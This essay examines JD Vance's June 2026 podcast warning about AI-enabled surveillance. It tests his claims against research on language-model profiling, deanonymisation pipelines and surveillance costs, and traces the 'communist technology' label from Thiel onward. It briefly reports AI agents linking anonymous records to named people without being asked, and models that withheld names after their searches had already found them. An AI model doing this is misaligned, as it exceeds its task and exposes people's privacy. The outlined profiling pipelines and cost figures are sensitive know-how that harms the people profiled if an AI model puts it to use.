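# JD Vance's June 2026 warning about AI and mass surveillance

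## What Vance said about AI and surveillance in June 2026

On 18 June 2026, the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* released an interview with US Vice President JD Vance. The host, British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, asked Vance whether he was scared that artificial intelligence would put people out of work. Vance replied that other things scared him more, including surveillance. He said AI allows governments and corporations to watch people in new ways, and repeated a friend's remark that AI is a "communist technology". He said he did not want a social credit system that runs on AI, or some technology executive's score to stop anyone from buying a beer. The term "social credit system" comes from China, where the state keeps records, blacklists and ratings on the trustworthiness of firms and people.

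Vance said all this in six sentences of an interview that lasted an hour and 48 minutes. His exact words matter more than most guests' would, because he is the second-ranking member of a government that buys AI, makes rules for it and runs some of the largest intelligence services in the world.

Vance is the 50th vice president, under Donald Trump. He graduated from Yale Law School, represented Ohio in the Senate, and made his name with *Hillbilly Elegy*, a memoir of his poor and chaotic childhood. He has also worked in the technology business. According to *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned*, a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, the investor Peter Thiel met him at Yale in 2011 and later employed him at the firm Mithril Capital.

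The Trump administration has backed the AI industry from the start. In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that such meetings tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse" (Roll Call, 2025). Soliman (2025), in *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine*, described the policy behind the speech as a rejection of earlier administrations' regulatory caution. In June 2026 the administration also tightened its control over frontier models, the most capable AI systems. An executive order that month asked developers to give officials early access to such models voluntarily, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in the legal publication Lawfare (October 2026).

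Surveillance is the systematic gathering or analysis of information about people to know, influence or control what they do. Targeted surveillance means watching particular people chosen beforehand for a stated reason, such as when police tap one suspect's phone. Mass surveillance means watching or analysing all or much of a population without prior suspicion of the individuals in it. A city does this when it photographs the number plate of every passing car and keeps the pictures, even if nobody ever looks at most of them. Much of the recent worry about AI concerns language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise, compare and write. Many also read images and sound.

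### The interview

On Tuesday 16 June, Vance went on the ABC talk show *The View* to promote his new book, *Communion: Finding My Way Back to Faith*, about how he lost and recovered his Christian belief. Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *JD Vance went on television to plug a faith memoir*, that the hosts spent most of the nearly hour-long appearance on Jeffrey Epstein, the economy and immigration.

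He had recorded Bartlett's podcast the day before. "We're taping this interview, I guess, June 15th," he says in The Singju Post's (2026) transcript. His comment to Bartlett that the United States announced its peace agreement with Iran "yesterday" supports that date, as he also discussed the agreement on CNBC on Monday 15 June (CNBC, 2026).

In The Diary Of CEO's *Vice President JD Vance* (2026), AI comes up after 87 minutes on childhood, immigration, war and religion, and fills about eleven minutes, according to the chapter times in the show's listing. Bartlett called the change of subject "a little bit of a hard turn". He said that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk have both talked about AI in dystopian terms. He added that perhaps only ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, was as unpopular as AI in the United States, and that students had recently booed Eric Schmidt, the former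 head of Google, every time he mentioned AI in a graduation speech. He then asked Vance about the economy and unemployment, without mentioning surveillance.

Vance said he was "less scared about that than I am about other things". He suggested that the heads of AI companies have a reason to sound dystopian, because it works as "a form of viral marketing" by implying that a product frightening enough to worry people must work. A forecast can be good advertising and still be right, and Vance did not rest his case on this point. He turned next to history.

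Vance said that in the early 2010s he had believed rich economies inevitably move from farming to factories to services, and that machines had taken the factory jobs his friends and family lost. He now thinks that story is false. He argued that manufacturing employment grew, but in other countries, and that people more often lose their jobs to outsourcing or immigration than to machines. The Industrial Revolution ended with more people in work than before it, so he expects AI to make workers more productive, change many jobs and destroy some. He said he had seen no evidence in the data that mass unemployment is coming.

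Vance drew his first real worry from the same history. Industrialisation made the rich much richer, and he said this led to fascism and communism in Europe. He said people hate being poorer than others, even when they own iPhones. He contrasted this with Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on capital and labour, *Rerum Novarum*, which he credits with the idea that workers should bargain with employers collectively.

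He raised surveillance only after all that, saying, "The one other thing I really worry about with AI is surveillance." The passage runs about ninety words, including that sentence, and he then went straight back to employment, predicting no mass unemployment but possibly "mass inequality". Despite the passage's length and position, his choice of verbs suggests that surveillance was more than an afterthought. He said inequality "does worry" him, but about surveillance he said "that scares me a lot" and, three sentences later, "That scares me too." Surveillance is the only danger in the answer for which he used "scares" so directly.

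### Four claims in six sentences

The surveillance passage contains four claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. AI lets governments and corporations surveil people in new ways. Vance's phrase is "very profound and different ways".
2. AI is "fundamentally a communist technology". He credits this to an unnamed friend, though he had taken up the phrase himself at a Bitcoin conference in May 2025, an appearance that Crouse (2025), in *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In*, covered.
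3. He does not want a social credit system "powered by AI".
4. He does not want a person to be unable to buy a beer because "some tech CEO" has given that person a score from an algorithm "that nobody actually understands".

The statement about new ways to surveil people is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is what AI systems can do that older tools could not. In the transcript, it is also part of the friend's remark, since Vance says the friend called AI communist "in that" it allows this kind of surveillance. Vance adopts this reason in the next sentence by saying that it scares him, and he had voiced a similar worry about companies before, in a remark that Market Realist quoted. It is less clear whether he fully agrees with the label, because he neither defends it nor distances himself from it.

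Vance's remarks about social credit and the beer only say what he does not want. He does not claim that anyone in the United States is building such a system, or that one is likely. This makes the remarks hard to refute, but also rather weak as a warning unless something like it already exists or is within reach.

In the beer example, Vance objects both that a score can shut a person out of an ordinary purchase and that nobody can explain the score. A rating that no one understands does little harm if nothing depends on it, but a company could publish every rule behind its rating and still use it to refuse customers. A law that forced companies to explain their scores would therefore address only the second complaint. The first would require a limit on what a score may decide.

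Vance's general claim covers both governments and corporations, but the villain in his concrete example is the head of a technology company, and no government official appears in it. He also doesn't say what sort of AI he means. An "artificial intelligence algorithm" that scores people could be a statistical formula of the kind lenders have used for decades, or a language model that reads someone's messages and forms a judgement. The danger from a formula would be an old one that has grown, while a language model would pose a newer one.

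### A remedy for inequality, none for surveillance

Bartlett did not follow up on surveillance. He asked next about the first American trillionaire, the money that will flow to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies.

Vance said he prefers "predistribution", which means giving workers bargaining power over wages early on, rather than letting companies accumulate trillions and taxing them afterwards. He said a single worker cannot negotiate with the head of Anthropic, but workers acting together might. He applied the idea to culture too, recalling that Hollywood in the 1950s and 1960s consulted religious leaders about its films though no law required it. He said everyone should have "a seat at the table", but admitted that he had not worked out how this would function in the age of AI. A few days later,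 Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that he was not surprised the administration had no plan for AI's effects on workers, since no other country seemed to have a thought-out one either.

Vance did not offer even a rough plan for dealing with surveillance. He did not name a law he would change or a practice he would end, or say who should oversee the people doing the watching. The seat-at-the-table idea does not easily apply to surveillance either. Workers can bargain because they can withhold labour their employer needs, but people whose data a company or agency already holds have much less to withhold.

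In the exchange about ownership, Vance said that Trump likes the idea of the United States taking a stake in AI companies, as a kind of sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns), though perhaps not at 50 per cent. Moments earlier, Vance had said that AI helps governments and corporations surveil people. Neither man remarked that partial state ownership of the leading AI companies would link the two.

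Trump adviser David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had made almost exactly the same objection nine days before the taping. He said the Sanders plan would speed up the fusion of companies and government and make censorship and surveillance easier, and that it could end in a "CCP-style social credit system" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). New Kerala's *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'* (2026) carried his remarks on 6 June.

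Vance's critics on the right were using the phrase as well. In January the commentator Alex Stein had called him "the Palantir president", after the data-analysis company that sells to the US government, and joked that Trump's supporters would welcome a social credit score if it helped to remove immigrants. Media Matters collected that remark with others like it. When Vance said he did not want social credit, his own side had recently used the expression against both Sanders and him. It is unclear whether he had either attack in mind.

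### First coverage, and the word "mass"

Most of the early attention went to other parts of the episode. The podcast's makers put the Iran ceasefire in the title and summarized the AI part as saying that AI "won't take your job but will make the rich dramatically richer", without mentioning surveillance. The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Confronted With His Embarrassing Trump Quotes* led with a passage Bartlett read aloud from an anti-Trump article Vance wrote in 2016. Online posts about the AI remarks tended to lead with the phrase "communist technology".

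On the evening of 18 June, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti led with surveillance in *Вэнса пугает возможное использование ИИ для массовой слежки* (2026), a title that translates as "Vance is frightened by the possible use of AI for mass surveillance". The report consists of one quotation and a little context. It leaves out the word "communist", social credit, the beer and the whole argument about inequality. It also leaves out the friend whose remark Vance was repeating, so the second half of that remark reads as Vance's own flat statement. The agency wrote that he was not worried about AI's effect on the labour market, which is stronger than what he said. He was "less scared" of it, and he expected some people to lose their jobs.

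"Mass surveillance" is the agency's phrase. In the transcript, Vance says "surveillance" and "surveil", and uses "mass" only for unemployment, joblessness and inequality. The Singju Post edits lightly, including by masking swearing, so small words may differ from the recording. But the Russian quotation, translated back into English, mentions the same governments and corporations and expresses the same fear, also without the word "mass".

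The paraphrase is still fair, because a score that decides who may buy a beer requires a file on everyone who might want one, whether or not they have done anything to attract attention. Keeping such files is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense.

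## What AI adds to surveillance

Files on nearly everyone already exist. Phones record where people go, banks and shops record what they buy, and data brokers, which are companies that collect personal data and sell it, combine the records into profiles. So if Vance is right that AI lets governments and corporations surveil people in "very profound and different ways", the novelty has to lie mostly in what they can do with the data. The usual argument for his view is about labour:

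1. Governments and companies already collect a great deal of data on almost everyone.
2. They could not use most of it, because people had to read it and join it together.
3. AI does that reading and joining cheaply.
4. So an organisation that could once watch only a few people closely can now watch everyone.

People at frontier AI labs made the first two points in a statement quoted in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *i want the deal that the us government got*. They wrote that employers, insurers and data brokers hold behavioural profiles of most American adults, but that the data streams are "siloed, inconsistent, and require significant human effort to connect". They argued that AI could connect them by matching faces with location histories, payments and social ties for hundreds of millions of people at once. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology,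 also said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical".

The second premise is too strong. Laws, passwords, encryption and commercial rivalry also keep data apart, and using AI to read data at lower cost doesn't remove these barriers. The argument therefore covers only data the watcher can already get. For that data, it depends mostly on the third premise, which researchers have tested repeatedly since 2023.

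### Pictures and speech

A face recognition program finds the face in an image and turns it into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person produce similar lists, so the program looks for a match by comparing the list with those of people whose names are on file. A number-plate reader finds the plate, reads the characters and stores them with the time and place. Police forces used both tools before modern language models existed, but both tools supply a lot of the raw material for surveillance.

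One program turns recorded speech into text, and another translates the text if necessary. An agency that recorded phone calls in a rare language used to need a speaker of that language to listen to every hour of sound. With software, it can transcribe all the calls, search the text for a name, and have a linguist check only the passages that matter.

Models that read images can answer open-ended questions about footage. A plate reader can only report plates, but a model can search for a man carrying a ladder or describe what each person at a bus stop is doing. It can sometimes work out where a picture was taken. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a social media craze in April 2025 in which people uploaded photographs of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly. People probably shared its correct answers more eagerly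 than its mistakes, so the craze doesn't show how often it succeeds.

### The price of watching every camera

A rough calculation shows what such a model would cost if it watched all the time. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data, so the yearly bill is:

cameras × frames per camera per year × tokens per frame × price per token

Suppose a country has 100 million cameras, a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens. Each camera then supplies about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $0.626 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. Small models can cost much less, and the table uses a round figure of 10 cents per million tokens for them. The table also includes a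 guard who earns $20 an hour and watches 20 screens at once.

| Who watches | One camera for a year | 100 million cameras for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with 20 screens | $8,760 | $876 billion |
| Model at $0.626 per million tokens | $1,974 | $197 billion |
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $315 | $32 billion |

Staffing five million posts day and night would take about 24 million full-time guards, who would be impossible to hire at any price. The more expensive model still costs about a quarter as much as a guard, and using it for every post would cost more than the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies combined. A large state could afford to use the cheaper model.

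The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Most frames show an empty corridor or a parked car, and a simple motion detector that passed on one frame in ten would cut $32 billion to about $3 billion. But the figures cover only image input. If the more expensive model also wrote a 50-token description of every frame, at the $5 per million output tokens that Chen and colleagues give, the bill would rise by 40 per cent. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would also miss many passing cars.

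The calculation leaves out the hardest part, getting the footage. Many cameras save to a recorder in the back room of a shop, and nobody outside the shop can see the footage without asking for it, buying it or seizing it. But the calculation suggests that the cost of watching footage is ceasing to be the main obstacle to surveillance.

### Traits in ordinary text

Text is cheaper to process than video, and researchers have measured much better what models can infer from it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine language models. The best model was right 85 per cent of the time on its first guess and 95 per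 cent within three guesses, at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times their speed.

One writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual manoeuvre. Software that strips personal details from text did not prevent such guesses, because models also used slang and context.

In this study, a model's answer counted as right if it matched the answer of people who had read the same comments, and those people could have been wrong about a stranger's income. That weakens the study as a measure of how accurately a model can infer facts about someone. It matters less for the labour argument, which depends only on the model doing a human reader's job.

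*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) dropped the fixed list of traits. Its system uses agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a series of steps on their own. One agent plans, another fetches posts, a third extracts personal details and a fourth removes contradictions. For 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each, the system produced about 86 attributes per person, more than 120 times faster than human profilers and at a fiftieth of the cost. One user revealed something about his height by wondering whether he would fit into a Miata, a small sports car. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences without asking the Reddit users whether they were correct. They accepted every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was nearly all of them.

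Governments may also use AI to infer people's political views. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two widely used models on posts from Reddit and Debate.org, a debating site. Both models could identify a person's political side even from conversations that were not about politics. They did considerably better when the researchers combined guesses from many posts by the same person. A single weak guess is of little use, but someone who has posted for ten years has supplied material for thousands of guesses.

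AI also creates new material to read. More people now let AI assistants book hotels and answer messages for them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what those messages reveal. They invented ten people and filled an assistant's memory with records about one of them, three of which pointed to a private fact such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then handled a routine request that did not require the fact. A second model read only the request and the reply, and tried to guess the fact.

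When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the private fact outright. The second model still had it among its top three guesses for at least one of five replies in 25.2 per cent of cases, after the researchers subtracted the guesses that also came up when the memory held no such fact. The figure was about 16 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. A request for a fridge to keep medicine in and a low-sugar breakfast can be enough to suggest diabetes. Counting a correct guess on any of five replies raises these rates, and the people were invented. But a hotel chain that receives millions of such messages could draw up a list of probable diabetics without seeing anyone's medical records.

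### Names behind anonymous accounts

A list of traits does more harm once it is linked to a name. Deanonymisation, or working out who is behind an anonymous account or record, is older than language models. Researchers showed decades ago that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87 per cent of Americans, and later that a few film ratings could link an anonymous Netflix customer to a public profile on the film site IMDb. These methods needed structured data. Identifying someone from ordinary posts meant hiring a skilled investigator, and most people who wrote under a made-up name were safe because that was too much trouble.

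*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that protection still holds. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

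The same researchers built a second system that matches accounts in bulk, without a web search:

1. A model reads each person's posts and extracts the details that could help to identify them.
2. A program converts those details into lists of numbers and finds the most similar profiles in a large pool.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system gives each match a confidence score, and the user keeps only matches above a chosen level.

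They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the people, compared with 0.1 per cent for a version of the older Netflix method. With the threshold set so that 90 per cent of answers were right, the share found fell only from 68 to 55 per cent as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

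How much a person has written matters more. In another test, on film forums, the system found 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

People who link their LinkedIn page to a forum account have made little effort to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, so these rates are probably too high for the average user. Rates were lower for a set of interviews about work that Anthropic published with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and judged that it had identified nine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and could verify 43 matches (3.4 per cent). They used a small model, and many of the interviews may contain too little information. Still, the typical person is closer to these interviewees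 than to a forum user with a long public career.

Wen and Li then built a test with known answers. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed direct identifiers, and used 15 model set-ups to try to identify the speakers. The best five correctly identified 47 to 48 per cent. In six set-ups, the answers that the model marked as highly confident were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, so a user could discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only those answers. Everyone in the test had a public presence online, and Wen and Li warn against treating the figures as a rate for the whole population.

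Two of the five best set-ups used models whose weights anyone can download, so a company's safeguards would not stop a determined user. Masking names and places did not help much either. The pair masked 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, and 85.3 per cent were still solved by at least one. On the unmasked versions of those interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, scored 42 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, scored 95 per cent at its highest effort setting. This comparison somewhat overstates progress, because the older model was small and did not reason at length.

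In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix problem. AI agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities in the version with the least data, against 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In the paper's other tests, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. An analyst who asks for a summary of anonymous complaints might therefore get the complainants' names as well.

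### Whole profiles

In the deanonymisation tests, the system starts with text and looks for a name. Chen and colleagues instead started with a name and an employer or university, and had an agent search the web, read pages, look at photographs and follow links. After each round, the agent updated its file on the person and chose what to look for next. The first targets were 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, all first authors at a computer science conference.

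Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected 96 facts per person on average, of which 93 per cent were correct. It took 21 minutes and cost less than $3. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent collected about six times as many facts, but each file contained around seven false statements. A version on GPT-4o took five minutes and found 70 facts, though it refused to work on 30 per cent of the targets.

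In a second round, 30 volunteers from different walks of life checked their own files and confirmed 92 per cent of the facts. In one case the agent combined location tags from cafés near the volunteer's workplace, weekend posts from another city and reviews of expensive restaurants. This let it work out the volunteer's weekly journey, where the family home was and roughly how rich the person was, none of which appeared in any single post.

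The sample is small, and about half the main participants were scholars, who leave more traces online than most people. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of how investigators use AI on public sources, found that across the field, demonstrations of what systems can do have far outpaced proper evaluation. The experiments do support the third premise, that AI can do this work cheaply, but the evidence is strongest for people who write a lot in public and much weaker for everyone else.

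### A change of kind or of degree

Governments watched whole populations long before AI. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ended up with roughly 90,000 full-time staff for about 16 million people, and many more informers. A force of the same relative size in the United States would have about 1.8 million staff. A sceptic can therefore argue that AI only makes an old practice cheaper. Lermen and colleagues partly agree, because their models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but at a lower cost.

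The sceptic's case is stronger than it first looks, because a rich and determined state could have compiled a basic profile of every American from public sources without AI. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, an expert needed 18 minutes per profile. At that rate, profiling 330 million people would take about 100 million hours, or a year's work for some 56,000 people, which is fewer than the Stasi employed.

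Without AI, the state could not have made the files detailed and kept them current. At $3 each, detailed profiles of 330 million people would cost just under $1 billion, and a new set every month would cost about $12 billion a year. Keeping up that pace would take nearly 700,000 human experts, and they would still find only a sixth of the facts. This is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to change which projects anyone would seriously attempt.

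Two other changes look more like differences in kind. One is that surveillance needs fewer people to cooperate. A secret police force depends on clerks, translators and informers, any of whom can refuse, gossip or go to a newspaper. If software does the reading, fewer people see enough to object. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by someone at OpenAI, points out that the public might never have heard of overreach by the National Security Agency without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its files in 2013.

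AI also changes who can carry out surveillance. Only a state could run the Stasi, but a private company, a political campaign or a stalker can afford the $3. This supports the half of Vance's claim about corporations and extends it to individuals, whom he did not mention.

### False alarms

Often the watcher wants to find a few dangerous people among a great many harmless ones, not to know about everyone, as the argument has assumed so far. In that case, even a small error rate can wrongly flag many harmless people.

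Suppose a system scans 330 million people to find 3,000 attackers. It catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which would be an extraordinary performance.

- Attackers flagged: 3,000 × 0.99 = 2,970
- Innocent people flagged: 329,997,000 × 0.001 = about 330,000
- Share of flags that are right: 2,970 ÷ 332,967 = about 0.9 per cent, or one in 112

Although the system is very accurate about each person, almost all its alarms are false because innocent people outnumber attackers by 110,000 to one. For half the alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about nine innocent people in a million.

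Such a system could still be useful. A person it flags has a one in 112 chance of being an attacker, compared with one in 110,000 for a random person. If each flag took an investigator an hour to check, about 185 people could get through the whole list in a year, which any large police force could manage. A second automatic check could shorten the list further. If it also caught 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the innocent people, nearly half the people left on the list would be attackers. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but the second model may well flag the same innocent chemistry teacher as the first.

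The harm depends on what happens after someone is flagged. If an officer only reads their file, most of the 330,000 innocent people flagged will never know. If the system automatically denies them a flight, a bank account or, in Vance's example, a beer, they all lose something they were entitled to, and the operator can still truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Repeated scans make this worse. A monthly scan could flag close to four million innocent people in a year if the errors are random, or the same people every month if they are not.

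A system can protect itself to some extent by staying silent when it is unsure. Lermen and colleagues calculated how their matching system would do if hardly anyone it searched for was in the pool at all. They write precision, the share of answers that are right, as

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match. Among those searches, T is the rate of correct answers and M is the rate of wrong answers. F is the rate at which the system names somebody when there is no match. They estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 has a match, the system would still correctly identify about 9 per cent of the people who have one, and 90 per cent of its answers would be right.

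The estimate deserves some caution. With those numbers in the formula, F can be at most about one in a million, but the experiment included only 5,000 searches without a match, too few to measure a rate that low. Even if the system made no mistakes in those searches, its true error rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million, and then most of its answers would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues call the wider conclusion a conjecture.

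Mistakes in this area also tend to identify the wrong person rather than no one. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right person had appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6 per cent of them, it named another specific person.

Better accuracy would not remove every danger, either. A government that wants to punish a critic already has the name, and can search that person's file until it finds an unpaid tax bill or an old joke about drugs. The low base rate that makes it hard to find one attacker among 110,000 people does not protect the critic, because nearly everyone has done something that could be used against them. People who favour more surveillance reply that many crimes go unsolved and that cameras help to solve them. The same system can help solve crimes and be used to punish critics, so much depends on who may search it and for what.

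### Whether people hold back

Surveillance might also do harm without flagging anyone, if people who feel watched stop reading or saying certain things. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and commentators often treat it as obvious. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) asserts that individual freedom diminishes as AI surveillance grows, and Lermen and colleagues list chilling effects among the possible harms of their findings, but neither measured such an effect.

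Chen and colleagues showed their volunteers what the agent had found, and 75 per cent discovered information that somebody had published without their consent. Participants then stopped posting on the platforms that had exposed them most and began to unlink their accounts. The researchers also analysed 2,159 comments on a Chinese social media case in which AI search tools had compiled information about students, and found a widespread sense of helplessness.

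So people can change what they publish once they see what a machine can infer from it, but this is far from proof of a chilling effect. The participants were few and had volunteered for a privacy audit, there was no comparison group, and the researchers followed no one for long. Each person saw a detailed file about themselves, whereas most people under surveillance only vaguely suspect that somebody may be looking. The changes were also mostly sensible. Someone loses very little by no longer tagging the location of the family home. Giving up criticism of the government is a much greater loss, and the study doesn't show how common that reaction is. A better test would follow people who know that a government reads their posts, such as the visa and green card applicants whose social media the Department of Homeland Security screens, according to Brookings.

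### Where mass surveillance begins

Mass surveillance, unlike targeted surveillance, covers people whom nobody suspected beforehand. The Stasi clearly practised it, but AI makes several borderline cases more common.

An agency might lawfully buy the phone locations of 50 million people. If an analyst looks up one man whom the police already suspect, the search is targeted, even though the purchase included everybody else's data. If the analyst asks which phones were near a protest, the answer may contain only 2,000 phones, but the program has searched all 50 million to find them, and nobody suspected their owners beforehand. The second search fits the definition of mass surveillance even though the agency paid for the data, whatever the purchase means for legality. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* similarly describes OpenAI's understanding with the Pentagon as ruling out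 domestic mass surveillance, including by analysis of commercially available information.

A model that reads everyone's messages and shows a human only the few it flags is a harder case. It counts as surveillance from the first message it reads, because the definition covers analysing as well as watching. Its operator could still say that nobody watched the other people, since no person saw their messages. Email providers already run spam filters over nearly every message, and few people call that surveillance. But a spam filter sorts mail for the person who receives it, while the flagging system exists so that an authority can find out what people are doing and act on it.

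Such a system can also find more than it shows. When Wen and Li told their models to protect privacy, many stopped naming the person. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. An operator who keeps the search logs would therefore still have the name.

The same public cameras can be used for very different kinds of surveillance. A guard who glances at a live picture of a station platform is watching a place, and forgets most of what he sees. If the station keeps recordings for a month and police retrieve ten minutes of footage after a robbery, the search is still fairly narrow, though the recordings cover everyone. Running face recognition over the whole month, at every station in the country, would produce a record of millions of people's journeys. This would require no new cameras, and passengers who accepted the cameras when only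 a guard was looking would have no way of noticing the change.

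## The claim that AI is a communist technology

The experiments on profiling and deanonymisation largely support the reason Vance's friend gave for calling AI communist. But a tool can be very good for surveillance without being communist, and the label's meaning has changed several times since the investor Peter Thiel applied it to AI in 2018.

### Thiel and Hoffman at Stanford

On 31 January 2018 Thiel appeared at Stanford University with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. They had met there in a philosophy class and had both worked at PayPal, but Thiel backed Trump in 2016 and Hoffman backed Hillary Clinton. The historian Niall Ferguson moderated and, according to crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, asked whether politics would remain a contest of left and right or become something else, such as authoritarians against democrats.

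Thiel replied that technologies do not fit neatly into such pairs, and that predicting their politics was a "treacherous business". He was more interested in whether they centralise or decentralise. In the fullest version of what came next, on the technology site CTOvision, he said, "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing." He then put this "more ideologically", saying that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. Crypto means cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, digital money whose records thousands of computers keep jointly, without a central bank.

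So "communist" was at first a livelier word for "centralising". Repression also came up in the conversation. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) places the remark just after a question about regimes that use technology to restrict freedom. The Stanford Daily's *Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman talk political progressiveness, inequality in Silicon Valley* (2018) left the remark out and opened with Thiel's complaint that Silicon Valley, which leans heavily Democratic, is "a one-party state".

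Hoffman accepted the contrast but changed the labels. According to crypto.news, which draws on the business magazine Inc., he called crypto "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law". Hoffman has a point, since people depend on many central institutions, including courts and land registries, without thinking of them as communist. But the rule of law also requires that people can find out the rules and that the rules bind the rulers, and a central database guarantees neither. Hoffman's label presupposes a benign central authority, much as Thiel's presupposes a tyrannical one.

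### What Thiel added in 2019

Thiel explained himself at greater length in a November 2019 lecture on scale. In the transcript, Manhattan Institute's *2019 Wriston Lecture* (2019), he argues that growth can change what a thing is. He said that a candidate with 70 per cent of the vote has a stronger mandate than one with 51 per cent, but that a candidate with 99.99 per cent is probably in North Korea. He put "AI, big data, centralized databases, surveillance" among the things that may turn bad as they grow, and compared the result to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*.

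An audience member then asked why AI was communist. After "a lot of qualifiers", Thiel said that in practice people mostly talk about using AI to monitor others and "know more about people than they know about themselves". At the limit, he said, this might solve the problems that Austrian school economists found in central planning and so let communism work, though perhaps only as a political theory, not an economic one. He added that AI is "literally communist because China loves AI; it hates crypto", and that ordinary people find AI creepy.

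The remark that China loves AI is the weakest of these arguments. The Chinese government also loves high-speed trains, which does not make them communist, and the American government loves AI too. Boing Boing (2019) read the Sauron passage as an argument for cryptocurrency. That seems right, and a contrast meant to promote cryptocurrency is a poor guide to AI. But Thiel's financial interests were mixed, because he had also co-founded Palantir.

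Thiel returned to the line in February 2023, when he told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that AI was "a centralizing version of tech" and that the Chinese Communist Party was probably the worst actor that could have it. Benzinga's *Peter Thiel's Tech Prophecy* reported that in August 2024 he repeated the comparison to the podcaster Joe Rogan.

The investor Marc Andreessen changed the claim when he repeated it. In a June 2021 interview that Future of Capitalism (2021) excerpted, he credited Thiel with the view that AI is "in some sense a left wing idea", because centralised machines make decisions from the top down, while crypto is right-wing. This shifted the claim from how power is organised towards American party politics.

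### From Bitcoin to beer

Vance's speech to the Bitcoin conference in May 2025 is similar to Andreessen's version of the claim. He said that smart right-wing people in technology tend to like Bitcoin, while "very smart Left-wing people in tech tend to be attracted to AI". UnHerd described him as half joking when he called AI communist. Market Realist's *JD Vance is worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans* (2026) uses the phrase "a left-leaning or communist technology", which treats the two adjectives as close in meaning. Vance advised his audience of Bitcoin owners to keep an eye on AI because it would affect their investment.

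In that sense the claim is about who builds AI and how they vote. It could become true or false as AI engineers' politics changed, even if the technology, including face recognition, worked as before.

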